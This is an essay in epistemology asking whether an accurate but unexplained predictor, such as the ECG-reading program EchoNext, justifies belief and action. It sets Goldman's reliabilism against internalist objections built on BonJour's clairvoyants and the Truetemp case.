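# Whether a reliable but unexplained predictor can justify belief and action

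## The question and the terms it needs

An unexplained predictor is a person or machine that is right often enough to be worth consulting, though nobody can say how it reaches its answers. A ward nurse who can often tell which patients will be worse by morning can be one, and so can a computer program that was trained on examples instead of given written rules. Philosophers disagree about whether such accuracy justifies believing an answer and whether it justifies acting on one. Most of the dispute belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, but some belongs to ethics because the answers are often about other people.

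The program EchoNext, for example, uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of structural heart disease, a group of conditions that includes heart failure and damaged valves. Doctors normally confirm such disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that costs more and is harder to get. Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) describes a comparison in which EchoNext had an accuracy of 77% and 13 cardiologists had an accuracy of 64%. The study, as quoted by the medical news site AJMC (2025), found that the program alone still did significantly better than the cardiologists when they were shown its results, so they would have done better by copying it.

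EchoNext gives no reasons for its output. The review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* reports that programs of this type detect patterns across the whole waveform that human readers cannot perceive, so a cardiologist who rechecks the trace may not find what triggered the alert. Another review, *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, lists limited explainability among the weaknesses of such tools. In June 2026, Medical Economics (2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, had still cleared EchoNext for six uses.

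### Four questions

Suppose EchoNext flags the trace of a patient who feels well. The question "Should the doctor trust it?" combines at least four separate questions.

- *Is the belief in the output justified?* This is about a single claim, that this patient has heart disease.
- *Is the belief that the program is reliable justified?* Here the evidence is of another kind: trials, the hospitals that ran them, the sorts of patients who took part.
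- *Is acting on the output justified?* The answer depends on accuracy, and also on what the action costs and what happens if nobody acts.
- *Can the person who acts answer to those affected?* The patient may ask why, and may want to dispute the reply.

Acting on a predictor's output can be reasonable even when believing it outright is not. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that when rECHOmmend, an older program of the same sort, was set to catch 90% of cases, only 42% of the patients it flagged had the disease within a year. A doctor who believed that each flagged patient had the disease would be wrong more often than right. The doctor may believe only that a flagged patient's chance of disease is about four in ten. Sending every flagged patient for an ultrasound could still be sensible, since the scan is harmless and a missed case of valve disease may not be. The same review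 notes, however, that nobody has yet shown that this kind of screening saves lives.

The program's accuracy also fell in patients who already had heart failure or a pacemaker. So even a doctor with excellent grounds for calling rECHOmmend reliable in general can have poor grounds for believing its output about a patient with a pacemaker.

Justifying a decision to the person it affects is a separate matter. Most patients sent for a scan will accept the explanation "The program flagged you, and it is worth a check." Far fewer people would accept that kind of explanation from a judge who kept them in jail because of a risk score, even if the score were just as accurate.

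The remaining question is whether a doctor can be justified in believing the program's output without being justified in believing that the program is reliable. Epistemologists have debated the general form of this question for decades, and their answers depend on what they take reliability and justification to be.

### Reliability and justification

A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Beddor (2026) gives the usual precise definition in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, which is that a reliable process yields a high ratio of true to false beliefs over some relevant range of situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes two readings of that ratio, as a frequency, which covers what happens in the actual world, and as a propensity, which also covers what would happen in cases that never come up.

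A man who predicts the winners of ten football matches by tossing a coin will get all ten right once in 1,024 tries, on average. If he does so and never predicts again, his method is perfectly reliable as a frequency but no better than chance as a propensity. A track record, the list of observed successes and failures, is evidence of reliability, but his flawless one is misleading. For anyone deciding about the next case, reliability is the propensity, and it always holds over a stated range of cases.

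Nearly everyone who has written about this ratio is vague about how high it must be. It must be well above 50% but need not reach 100%. EchoNext's accuracy of 77% beats the doctors' 64%, but it may still be too low for outright belief. A comparison with doctors can show only that EchoNext is more reliable than they are, not that it is reliable enough to believe.

A belief is justified if the person holds it in a way that meets the standard for reasonable belief. A justified belief can still be false. For example, if a good laboratory accidentally swaps two samples, a doctor who relies on its report has a justified false belief about her patient's blood. She does not have knowledge, because knowledge requires truth. But truth is not enough for knowledge. In Beddor's example, someone who correctly guesses that the number of stars is even does not know that it is. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963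 that even a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Since every realistic predictor is sometimes wrong, the argument about unexplained predictors is mainly about justification.

Internalism is the view that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Externalism allows justification to depend on facts that she cannot access. Two doctors, for example, might have machines that look identical, the same printouts and the same memories of past success. Unknown to either, one machine has a fault that makes its readings worthless. For an internalist, the two doctors are equally justified in their beliefs about their patients, because nothing available to them differs. An externalist can say that only the doctor with the working machine has a justified belief. Beddor concedes that this brings an element of luck into justification, which some philosophers find hard to accept.

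Evidentialism holds that a belief is justified when the believer's total evidence supports it. A doctor who has read a sound trial of EchoNext has evidence for its output, while a colleague who knows nothing about the program has almost none. Most evidentialists are internalists, though Beddor points out that they need not be. Whether evidentialism is internalist depends on what counts as evidence, and in particular on whether evidence must be accessible through introspection.

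A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. It can bear on the conclusion, as when an ultrasound shows a healthy heart after EchoNext has flagged the trace. It can also bear on how the conclusion was reached. If a nurse mentions that she attached the electrodes in the wrong places, the doctor loses her reason for believing the output, even though she has learned nothing about the patient's heart.

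### Opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives the standard account of what it is for a process to be hidden. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if, at t, X does not know every epistemically relevant element of it. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. The weaker condition is easily met. Most people who take their temperature could not say how a digital thermometer works, and Humphreys notes that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of an instrument needs to know how it works.

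Three situations fit these definitions, and they call for different remedies.

A process may be opaque to the person using it but not to others. For example, the doctor using an ECG machine cannot explain how it works, but the engineer who designed it can, and the doctor can ask.

A predictor may be opaque to everyone at present. Many equations in physics have no known exact solution, so scientists use computers to approximate the answers step by step. Humphreys says that if mathematicians found an exact solution, the link between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. Until then, there is no expert to ask, but research may help.

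A predictor may also be unexplained because its process has too many steps for any human to survey. Checking a billion steps at one per second, without sleeping, would take almost 32 years. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, makes this practical limit part of the definition of opacity. On that definition, a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot follow the steps in time to make it, so a computation of a few thousand steps is opaque to a doctor who has to decide while the patient is in the room.

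Trained neural networks, the type of program to which EchoNext belongs, are opaque even to the people who build them, and the reason goes beyond the number of steps. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by numbers called weights, $w_i$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

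The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The developers start with arbitrary weights, run the network on examples with known answers, and use a procedure that shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. They repeat this many times, so nobody chooses the final weights. For EchoNext, the examples were more than 700,000 ECGs, each paired with an echocardiogram, according to the company's count in Medical Economics.

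Once a network is trained, anyone who has the file can read every weight and redo any multiplication. But the effect of a single weight, such as a 0.37 between two units in the middle of the network, depends on a vast number of others. The file doesn't show which weights jointly respond to, say, a thickened heart wall, or whether any do. The makers know how the training procedure works and what each unit computes, but not why the network flagged a particular patient. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that when a deep-learning system fails, its users cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a changed environment.

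Humphreys's definition fits this case awkwardly. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it never settles what the "epistemically relevant elements" are. If they are large chunks of a computation, there are few enough for a scientist to know about. If they are tiny steps, such as single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He was writing about computer simulations, but his definition suits neural networks better than Humphreys's because it attributes opacity to the difficulty of understanding why an outcome arises, not to unknown arithmetic steps. Treating opacity as a matter of degree also leaves room for partial explanations.

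### Why the question is pressing, and six answers to it

An expert could check a predictor's output by looking at the case herself as long as predictors were no better than experts, but that check is now failing. In 2026 Mayo Clinic announced results for REDMOD, a program for detecting pancreatic cancer on CT scans that radiologists had originally read as normal. International Business Times' *AI Spots Hidden Signs of Pancreatic Cancer Years Before Diagnosis* reports that REDMOD flagged 73% of the patients who were later diagnosed, while radiologists who reviewed the same scans identified 39%. In at least a third of these patients, REDMOD flagged a cancer that the radiologists missed. The program also wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the healthy people in a separate group, and the researchers want further tests before anyone uses it in routine care. If it reaches the clinic, a radiologist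 who looks again at a flagged scan and sees nothing will not know whether the flag is a false alarm or a cancer that only the program can detect.

Philosophers and others have taken six main positions on what to do with such an output. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and nothing defeats it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. Internalists answer that the believer also needs an accessible reason to trust the process. Computational reliabilists apply Goldman's idea to algorithms and argue that people can establish an algorithm's reliability from outside, through tests, sound methods and the institutions that vouch for it. Others think the lack of an explanation is itself a reason for doubt, because unexplained accuracy may depend on something that will be absent from the next case. Advocates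 of deference hold that a person with good evidence that a predictor forecasts better than she does should adopt its probability in place of her own. The sixth position concerns action and holds that people whose liberty, health or livelihood depends on an output have a claim to reasons they can examine and contest, even if the predictor is accurate.

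## Why reliabilists hold that a reliable process is enough

Reliabilism began as a theory of knowledge. In a short piece published in 1931, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. Beddor thinks this may be the earliest explicit statement of the idea. In 1973 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong compared belief to a thermometer. A good thermometer reads 20 degrees because the room is at 20 degrees, and the laws of nature ensure that the reading matches the temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong held that a belief not inferred from other beliefs is knowledge if it has properties that, given the laws of nature, guarantee its truth. On this account, a person can know that the room is warm without having reasons for the belief.

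In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) required only that a justified belief come from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He did not require a guarantee of truth, which no predictor of disease can offer. He also wanted to explain justification without using terms like "justified" or "good grounds", since an account that uses them leaves open what makes grounds good.

Goldman's argument starts with the causes of beliefs. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Mathematical truths cannot be false, so his belief could not have been wrong, but it is still unjustified. Goldman considered several such cases and concluded that the cause of the belief was at fault in each. Bad causes, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, mostly lead to error, while good causes, such as seeing, remembering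 and reasoning well, mostly lead to truth. More reliable processes also produce better justified beliefs. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, and close sightings are also right more often.

Reliability explains these judgments well, but an internalist can explain many of them too, by saying the close look gives the person better evidence. So the case for reliabilism depends on situations where the believer has a reliable process and little else.

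### The principles, applied to one belief

Goldman defines a process as a procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. He means a type of procedure that people use repeatedly, because a single use can't be right 80% of the time. He admitted that he could not say exactly how broadly to describe the type, which philosophers now call the generality problem. With some hesitation, he limited the process to events inside the believer's nervous system, because justification seemed to him to depend on how well a person handles the information that reaches her. EchoNext is therefore outside the doctor's process and only supplies an input to it, as a dark cloud does for someone who expects rain.

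Suppose EchoNext flags a patient who feels well, and the doctor comes to believe that he has structural heart disease.

Under the base clause, a belief is justified if it results immediately from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs. The doctor looks at the screen and believes that it shows a high-risk result. Her eyesight produced that belief and is reliable, so the belief is justified. But the belief is only about the screen, and she still has to draw a conclusion from it about the patient's heart.

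For inference, Goldman needed a different standard. A careful accountant who starts from false figures will reach false totals, and the fault is not in her arithmetic. He therefore distinguished two properties, which can be written as probabilities:

$$\text{reliable:}\quad P(\text{output true}) \text{ is high}$$

$$\text{conditionally reliable:}\quad P(\text{output true} \mid \text{inputs true}) \text{ is high}$$

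An inferred belief is justified if the beliefs it is based on are justified and the process that produced it is at least conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually yields true beliefs when its inputs are true. The doctor believes that the program flagged this patient and that most patients it flags have the disease, and she infers that this patient has it. The reliability of her inference depends on the proportion of flagged patients who have the disease. The inference would fail with the older program rECHOmmend, because fewer than half of the patients it flagged had the disease.

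It also matters how she acquired her inputs. In one of Goldman's examples, Humperdink learns a bogus rule of logic from a teacher called Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust, and uses it to reach a conclusion that happens to be true. Humperdink's belief is unjustified. The doctor's belief is also unjustified if her only source for the program's accuracy is a salesman she has no reason to trust, even if the salesman was right.

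Goldman conceded in a note that the inference clause counts the last belief in a chain of reasoning as justified even though errors add up along the chain. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all the steps are right 73% of the time in a chain of three and 35% in a chain of ten. Goldman replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem. That reply is fair for a theory of how people use the word, but it is less help to a doctor who reasons from a flag to a disease, then to its severity and then to the need for an operation.

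The last principle deals with defeat. In Goldman's example, Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that year are not real. The story is false, but Jones has no reason to think so. He ignores it and keeps believing his memories, which are accurate. Goldman judged that these beliefs are unjustified, although a reliable process produced them. He therefore added to the base clause the condition that the person has no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led her not to hold the belief if she had used it as well. Jones fails this condition because he could have thought about what his parents told him.

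The same condition can apply to the doctor. Suppose the hospital has circulated a notice that the current version of EchoNext is faulty. The notice is wrong, but the doctor has read it, has no reason to doubt it, and believes the flag anyway. Her belief is unjustified even though the program works properly.

An ultrasound that nobody has done yet is different, because Goldman did not want "available" to include gathering new evidence. He meant recalling evidence the person already has and working out what follows from it. So if nobody has ordered an ultrasound that would show a healthy heart, the doctor's belief can be false and still justified. Goldman admitted that "available" remains vague.

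### The argument from perception and memory

The main argument for reliabilism is that people constantly form justified beliefs through processes they cannot explain. A five-year-old who sees a cup on the table knows nothing about retinas. Many adults believe that Lincoln was born in 1809 but have no idea where they learned it. Goldman held that memory can preserve the justification of such a belief after the original evidence is gone, even if the believer could not defend it. If a justified belief required an explanation of the process behind it, almost nobody today would have a justified belief about a cup, and nobody would have had one before modern neuroscience. Since people do have such beliefs, the requirement is wrong. It would be odd to impose it only on a doctor who relies on a machine's prediction, especially since doctors also prescribe some medicines without knowing how they work.

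Instead of an explanation, a critic might require only that the believer justifiably believe her process is reliable. Goldman could not put that requirement in his base clause, because it uses the notion of justification, which he was trying to explain. He also considered requiring that she believe her process is reliable and that a reliable process produced this belief about reliability. He objected that animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, so they would have no justified beliefs.

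I think the two requirements should be kept apart in judging the argument.

The examples of sight and memory count heavily against requiring an explanation. They count less against requiring a reason to trust the process, because adults have plenty of reason to trust their eyes. They reach for cups all day and find them where they looked. A doctor whose hospital installed a program yesterday has no comparable reason to trust it. To reject the milder requirement, a reliabilist has to rely on the examples of children and animals, and an internalist can reply that a toddler's beliefs are reliable without being justified. Internalists also have a counterexample, the imaginary clairvoyant whose hunches are accurate but have no known source.

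Philosophers have looked for adults who resemble an unexplained machine. Goldman mentions savants who cannot report their calculations, but the most popular example is the chicken-sexer. Egg producers have little use for male chicks, so hatcheries employ people to separate the sexes soon after hatching. As philosophers usually tell the story, the sexers are almost always right and have no idea how they do it. Some versions add that the sexers think they use sight but actually use smell.

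The skill is real, but the documented version is less mysterious. Traditionally, the sexer opens the chick's vent and looks for a small bump. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar showed untrained people 18 photographs of this region, and they did only slightly better than chance. After brief instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, they did about as well on the photographs as a group of professionals. The story about smell seems to have no comparable evidence.

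A working sexer can also learn how often she is right, because the chicks' sex becomes apparent as they grow. She therefore has a reason to trust her judgment, even if she cannot fully describe how she makes it. Her case supports the claim that justification does not require a full explanation, but it does not show that accuracy is enough to justify belief for someone who has no evidence of that accuracy. Philosophers can stipulate a sexer without such evidence, but that example is hypothetical, like the clairvoyant.

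### What the process is when a person believes a machine

The argument from perception helps the doctor only if believing a machine's output is similar enough to seeing. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational beliefs*, argues that it is not. Seeing a bottle justifies the belief that there is a bottle, but seeing a phone display a traffic warning justifies, at best, the belief that the phone is displaying one. Grindrod classes beliefs taken from learning algorithms, like those taken from thermometers and calculators, as what the philosopher Ernest Sosa (2006) called instrumental beliefs.

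Sosa counts an instrument as reliable in a field only if, given how it is built and situated, it would not easily deliver a falsehood there. EchoNext, at 77% accuracy, would probably not meet this demanding standard. Sosa also held that people may by default accept what their senses deliver, but that "we need a rational basis for accepting the deliverances of our instruments" (quoted in Grindrod).

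Grindrod supports this with an imaginary app that appears on Bertrand's phone and displays a message that someone in California has read his paper and was not impressed. Bertrand does not know who made the app or how it works, and it comes with no claim to accuracy. Intuitively, he is not justified in believing the message.

Even if the app is always right, Goldman has a way to deny that Bertrand's belief is justified. He considered a person who believes whatever the Pope asserts, and thought that even if the Pope were infallible, this would not make the person's beliefs justified. He suggested that the relevant processes must be able to take inputs with any content, which rules out a process defined by what the Pope asserts. The same restriction seems to rule out "believing whatever this app displays". Bertrand's process would then be something broader, such as believing unknown apps, which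 is unreliable.

"Believing whatever EchoNext displays" is as narrow a process as the one in the Pope example. So on Goldman's original theory, a machine's accuracy does not by itself justify people in believing its output. Their own way of forming beliefs has to be reliable, which it could be in several ways.

The doctor may infer from the program's past success that its prediction is right. Goldman discussed a world in which wishful thinking happens to work, and remarked in a note that people there would have justified beliefs if they learned this by induction and reasoned from it. A doctor who reasons from EchoNext's trial results is in the same position, and the inference clause covers her. Her belief about the program must itself be justified, but this requirement is not internalist, because a reliable process must have produced the belief but she need not be able to defend it or even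 remember the trial. Grindrod adds that she could get such a belief from a trusted friend, or from knowing that the maker would not release a poor product.

A doctor who has seen hundreds of flags followed by ultrasounds may no longer infer disease from a flag but simply expect it, as a farmer expects rain from a dark cloud. Her process is then recognition learned from feedback. People learn to read clouds and sex chicks in the same way, so the process is not tied to one machine. If it is reliable, the base clause may apply to her belief about the heart. A colleague on his first day with the program cannot have this habit yet, so he still needs the inference.

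Another way to justify the belief would be to treat the output as testimony. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that people are entitled by default to believe what others tell them, because a statement presented as true normally comes from a rational source. Grindrod objects that this argument does not apply to an app, which has no beliefs or intention to communicate and is not a rational member of any community. The difference matters less for Goldman, since his clauses apply to what happens in the listener. If believing colleagues usually leads to the truth, the doctor can be justified in believing a colleague, even though his reasoning, like the program's, happens outside her head. But she can ask the colleague for his reasons, and he can be blamed if he was careless, whereas nobody can give her the network's reasons.

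Most users will rely on inference, so they will need a justified belief that the machine is reliable. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks what could justify that belief about deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He thinks scientists can be justified in holding it, but not on any of the familiar grounds.

Duede argues that a record of success is not enough on its own, because networks that score equally well in tests can behave very differently in use, and nobody can inspect their workings to find out which will fail. Such records did support trust in some instruments that nobody understood. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus to detect acids centuries before chemists had the idea of pH. Duede explains that a stable physical process connected these instruments to the world,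 so careful tests could establish the conditions under which they worked. A trained network runs on a physical computer, but a mathematical function that it learned from data determines its output.

Computer simulations also depend on mathematics, and their users often cannot check every step. Duede thinks they can still trust a simulation because they know which principles it applies and when those principles hold. Nobody can state the principles that a trained network applies, if it applies any. Trust in networks also cannot be modeled on trust in experts. A physicist can believe a theorem on a mathematician's word because the mathematician has a proof that other mathematicians can check, but nobody could examine a network's reasons for its output, even if it had any. Duede concludes that trust in these systems needs a new kind of justification. He looks for it in the study of networks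 by observation and experiment, and he considers these methods promising but immature.

Litmus and a neural network differ less than Duede suggests. A network whose weights no longer change is as stable as litmus, and gives the same output whenever it receives the same trace. Litmus also fails outside the conditions people have tested; chlorine, for instance, bleaches it. A chemist, though, can list the few conditions that matter, whereas two ECGs can differ in thousands of ways and nobody knows which of them affect the network. That makes it harder to tell which new cases a network's record applies to, but a reliabilist can accept this without accepting that the justification is of a new kind. On either view, the belief that the doctor on his first day forms about the patient is only as well justified as his belief that the program works on patients like this one.

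## Why internalists ask for a reason to trust the process

Internalists object that Goldman's base clause lets a person have a justified belief without any idea that a reliable process produced it. Most of them ask for a reason to trust the process, not an explanation of how it works. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour gave the best-known argument for this demand in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), using four imaginary clairvoyants.

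### Four clairvoyants and Truetemp

All four clairvoyants come to believe that the US president is in New York City. Each belief is true and comes from a clairvoyant power that is completely reliable in the circumstances. The clairvoyants differ in their evidence, which Hauptli (2013) sets out case by case in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*.

In BonJour's example, Samantha believes that she is clairvoyant, though she has no reason to think so and none to doubt it. She trusts this power when she comes to believe that the president is somewhere other than Washington, and she ignores strong evidence that he is there, including news reports, press releases and apparently live television pictures.

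Casper also believes that he is clairvoyant. He has tried many times to confirm this and always failed, so he has good evidence that he lacks the power.

Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such a power. She goes on believing that she has it.

Norman has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general, his own power, or the president's being in New York.

Externalists can handle Samantha by requiring that a believer have no strong reasons to think her belief false, and Casper and Maud by requiring that a believer have no strong reasons to think the process unreliable. Goldman's condition about defeat has much the same effect. But Norman has no contrary evidence, so he satisfies both conditions. Of the four cases, only his therefore tests the claim that reliability is enough when nothing defeats the belief.

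In 1990 Keith Lehrer published a similar case, about a man called Truetemp, that is closer to the problem of machines. In Beddor's telling, Truetemp goes to hospital for what he thinks is routine brain surgery, and the surgeon secretly implants a very accurate thermometer connected to a small computer that produces thoughts. After leaving, Truetemp suddenly thinks that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He believes it and never checks. Lehrer judged that Truetemp does not know the temperature, although his belief is as accurate as a reading from a good thermometer.

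### The argument

BonJour appealed to the feeling that Norman is unjustified and also offered an explanation of what Norman does wrong.

1. From Norman's own standpoint, it is an accident if his belief about the president is true, because he knows of no way in which he could have got the information.
2. It is irresponsible to hold a belief whose truth would be an accident from one's own standpoint.
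3. A belief that a person holds irresponsibly is not justified.
4. So Norman's belief is not justified, even though a reliable process produced it and he has no evidence against it.

If the argument works, reliability is not sufficient for justification, and adding "unless something defeats the belief" does not make it sufficient.

The claim about Norman's standpoint is unclear because it depends on how his belief seems to him. *The Subject's Perspective Objection to Externalism and Why it Fails* reads BonJour as comparing the belief to an unfounded hunch, which suggests that it seems like one to Norman himself. If it does, he has a reason to drop it, and a reliabilist can count that reason as a defeater. If the belief feels as solid to him as his belief that he is eating breakfast, it is harder to say what he should have noticed.

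BonJour answers that people have a duty to examine their beliefs critically, and that if Norman had done so, he would have found he had no idea how he could know where the president is. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, replied that almost nobody does this for the sense that tells people where their limbs are. Most people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, but they have no idea how they can tell and have never thought about it. Their beliefs are not irresponsible. The example shows that nobody has to investigate every source before using it. But people have the same kind of reason to trust this sense as to trust their eyes, since they can look down and find their legs where they felt them. Norman has no similar reason to trust his belief about the president.

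Zalabardo (2006) gives a more thorough criticism in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*. He argues that if a person has done her best, by her own lights, to find out whether something is true, she cannot be irresponsible from her own standpoint in believing the result. Doing one's best can require only what one is able to do. In his example, Clara is lost in the Marrakech souk with no map and nobody to ask, and she is firmly convinced that her hotel is to the right. Zalabardo thinks it would be wrong to accuse her of failing to do her best. Norman might be in the same position if he can think of no source he could consult that might change his mind.

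Clara's case is more convincing as a defence of acting on a feeling than of believing it. She has to go somewhere, and a weak feeling about the direction is better than none, so turning right is sensible even if she thinks she is quite likely wrong. Norman does not have to do anything about the president, so he could have no opinion. Zalabardo's standard is also very easy to meet. He accepts that a person who honestly holds science in low esteem may be responsible by her own lights in ignoring it, though others may criticise her. By that standard, a doctor who sincerely thought clinical trials worthless could responsibly trust any program that impressed her, though her patients would want more from her than sincerity.

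The step from irresponsible to unjustified is also open to doubt. Alvin Plantinga imagined that he had become convinced, for odd reasons, that he had a duty never to believe he was seeing something red. He resists such beliefs all morning in London, then gives in when he sees a large red bus. He violates what he takes to be his duty, but he seems to know that he is seeing something red. The example weakens the link between knowledge and duty, but it does less to defend Norman's belief, because the way the bus looks gives Plantinga an excellent reason for his.

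So the appeal to duty is the weakest part of BonJour's argument. An internalist can drop it and still hold that a person needs some reason to hold her beliefs, but then the argument no longer derives that requirement from anything an externalist already accepts.

### How reliabilists reply

Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence against his belief. If he had a clairvoyant power, he would by now have found himself believing things inexplicably and then discovering that they were true. He has noticed nothing of the kind, so he probably has no such power. This can be put in terms of odds. Let $C$ be the claim that Norman is clairvoyant and $N$ the fact that he has noticed no sign of it:

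$$\frac{P(C \mid N)}{P(\text{not } C \mid N)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(N \mid C)}{P(N \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a clairvoyant adult would have a 1 in 20 chance of never having noticed a past success, while an ordinary adult would almost certainly never have noticed one. Norman has noticed none, so the odds that he is clairvoyant fall to about 1/20 of what they were. Truetemp has similar evidence, because he has every reason to think that he is an ordinary man and that ordinary people cannot feel the temperature to a tenth of a degree.

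The reply works only if some time has passed. If the power arrived this morning, Norman would have noticed nothing either way, so the last fraction is close to one and the odds barely change. An adult would still know that people who claim to be clairvoyant usually turn out to be frauds. Beddor removes that knowledge by imagining Baby Norman, who lies in his crib, sees his mother, hears the dog and clairvoyantly believes that his father is in the kitchen. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified, and he takes the contrast with the adult to support Goldman's reply. Others feel that something is still wrong with the belief, and an internalist can reply that, like toddlers' beliefs, it is reliable without being justified. The examples do not settle the dispute, because people who disagree about Norman also disagree about the baby.

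BonJour used another case to attack Goldman's account of defeat. Cecil, a historian, answers a question correctly using ordinary historical methods. He also owns a crystal ball that usually answers such questions correctly but would have been wrong this time. If Cecil's belief is defeated whenever some other reliable process would have led him to drop it, the ball seems to defeat a belief based on good historical work. Goldman could answer that looking into the ball would be gathering new evidence, which he did not count as using an available process. The internalist has a simpler explanation, which is that a ball Cecil has no reason to trust cannot take away the justification he got from the archives, just as an untested program on a doctor's computer cannot cast doubt on an ultrasound she has already done.

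In 1992, Goldman took another approach, now called approved-list reliabilism, which aims to explain how people judge whether beliefs are justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people first form opinions about which processes are reliable and build mental lists of approved and disapproved ones. When they meet a new case, they check whether the process is on a list or resembles one that is. Eyesight is on the approved list, but Norman's power resembles telepathy and similar claimed powers, which most people disapprove of, so they call his belief unjustified even when they are told that he is always right.

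This may well be how people react to the story, but it doesn't settle whether they are right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a relevant earlier distinction of Goldman's between weak and strong justification. In a community where everyone trusts astrology, someone who believes her horoscope is weakly justified, since nobody around her could fault her for it, but not strongly justified, since that requires actual reliability. Norman is strongly but not weakly justified. Approved lists are especially unhelpful with new machines. One patient may think that a program that finds heart disease in an ordinary-looking trace resembles a blood test, and another that it resembles a palm reading, but neither can tell from the resemblance how often the program is right.

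Jack Lyons concedes that reliability is not enough for beliefs that do not rest on inference. In his view, such a belief must also come from what he calls a primal system, which develops through a combination of learning and inborn constraints and produces its outputs without any reasoning that the person can observe in herself. Eyesight qualifies, but Truetemp's implant does not, because he was not born with it and never learned to use it. Lyons suggests that readers imagine Norman's power as also recently acquired, perhaps from radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank.

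To support this, Lyons describes Nyrmoon, who belongs to an alien species that has evolved reliable clairvoyance as an ordinary sense. Nyrmoon has never thought about whether it works, but his clairvoyant beliefs seem justified. Beddor responds with Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon, who was born without the power but acquired an even better version from radioactive waste an hour after birth. On Lyons's view, her beliefs are unjustified and her cousin's are justified. Beddor doubts that, and it does seem odd that an hour should matter so much. He also reports Harmen Ghijsen's suggestion that readers judge Nyrmoon's beliefs justified because they naturally assume he has used his clairvoyance for years and has seen it work, for himself and for his neighbours. If we add to the story that he has seen no such thing, his belief looks much more like Norman's. So Nyrmoon's advantage seems to come from his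 experience of success, which is the kind of reason internalists ask for.

A reliabilist could accept this and add evidence to the theory. Juan Comesaña proposed a hybrid of reliabilism and evidentialism in 2010. Roughly, a belief is justified if the person bases it on evidence and basing that kind of belief on that kind of evidence is reliable. If Norman's belief just appears in his mind, he has no evidence to base it on, so it is unjustified on the hybrid view, as BonJour claims. But suppose Norman first has a compelling hunch and bases his belief on it. If the hunch is evidence, the hybrid view, like simple reliabilism, implies that his belief is justified, because his hunches are always right. A defender of the hybrid view could say that a hunch is evidence only for someone with a reason to trust hunches, but she would then be accepting the internalist's demand.

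Beddor concludes that many existing hybrids either do not fully solve the problems of reliabilism or give up what made it attractive. For instance, a hybrid that leaves evidence unexplained gives up Goldman's aim of explaining justification without terms like "evidence". Beddor is still cautiously optimistic and sketches two ways of building a better hybrid.

### How stable the judgments are

The argument so far has relied heavily on what people think about strange cases. In *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2008), Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg tested whether the judgment about Truetemp is stable. They gave university students several short stories and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the person in each story knew something. In their version of Truetemp, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right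 about the temperature, and he is unaware of the change.

The experimenters varied the order of the stories. Some students read about Charles just after a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemist learns from a journal that two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Others read about him just after a clear case of ignorance, in which a man has a special feeling about a coin toss and happens to be right. Students who had just read about the chemist were less willing to say that Charles knew the temperature than students who had just read about the coin. Since neither earlier story bears on whether Charles knows the temperature, the experimenters concluded that philosophers should not treat such judgments as evidence.

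The finding is less secure than it once seemed, because Adrian Ziółkowski later reported that he could not reproduce the effect. Also, the students were judging whether Charles knows the temperature, and someone can deny that he does while accepting that his belief is justified. Even if the effect is real, it counts equally against a reliabilist who appeals to her own judgment that Charles knows it.

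Zalabardo gives a different reason for caution. Most people are convinced that clairvoyance does not exist, so even when told to imagine that it does, they may call Norman unjustified because they cannot really believe that his process is reliable. Internalists already make a similar point about eyesight. When people judge that a woman on a platform knows a train is coming, internalists suspect that they are assuming, without saying so, that she has reason to trust her eyes.

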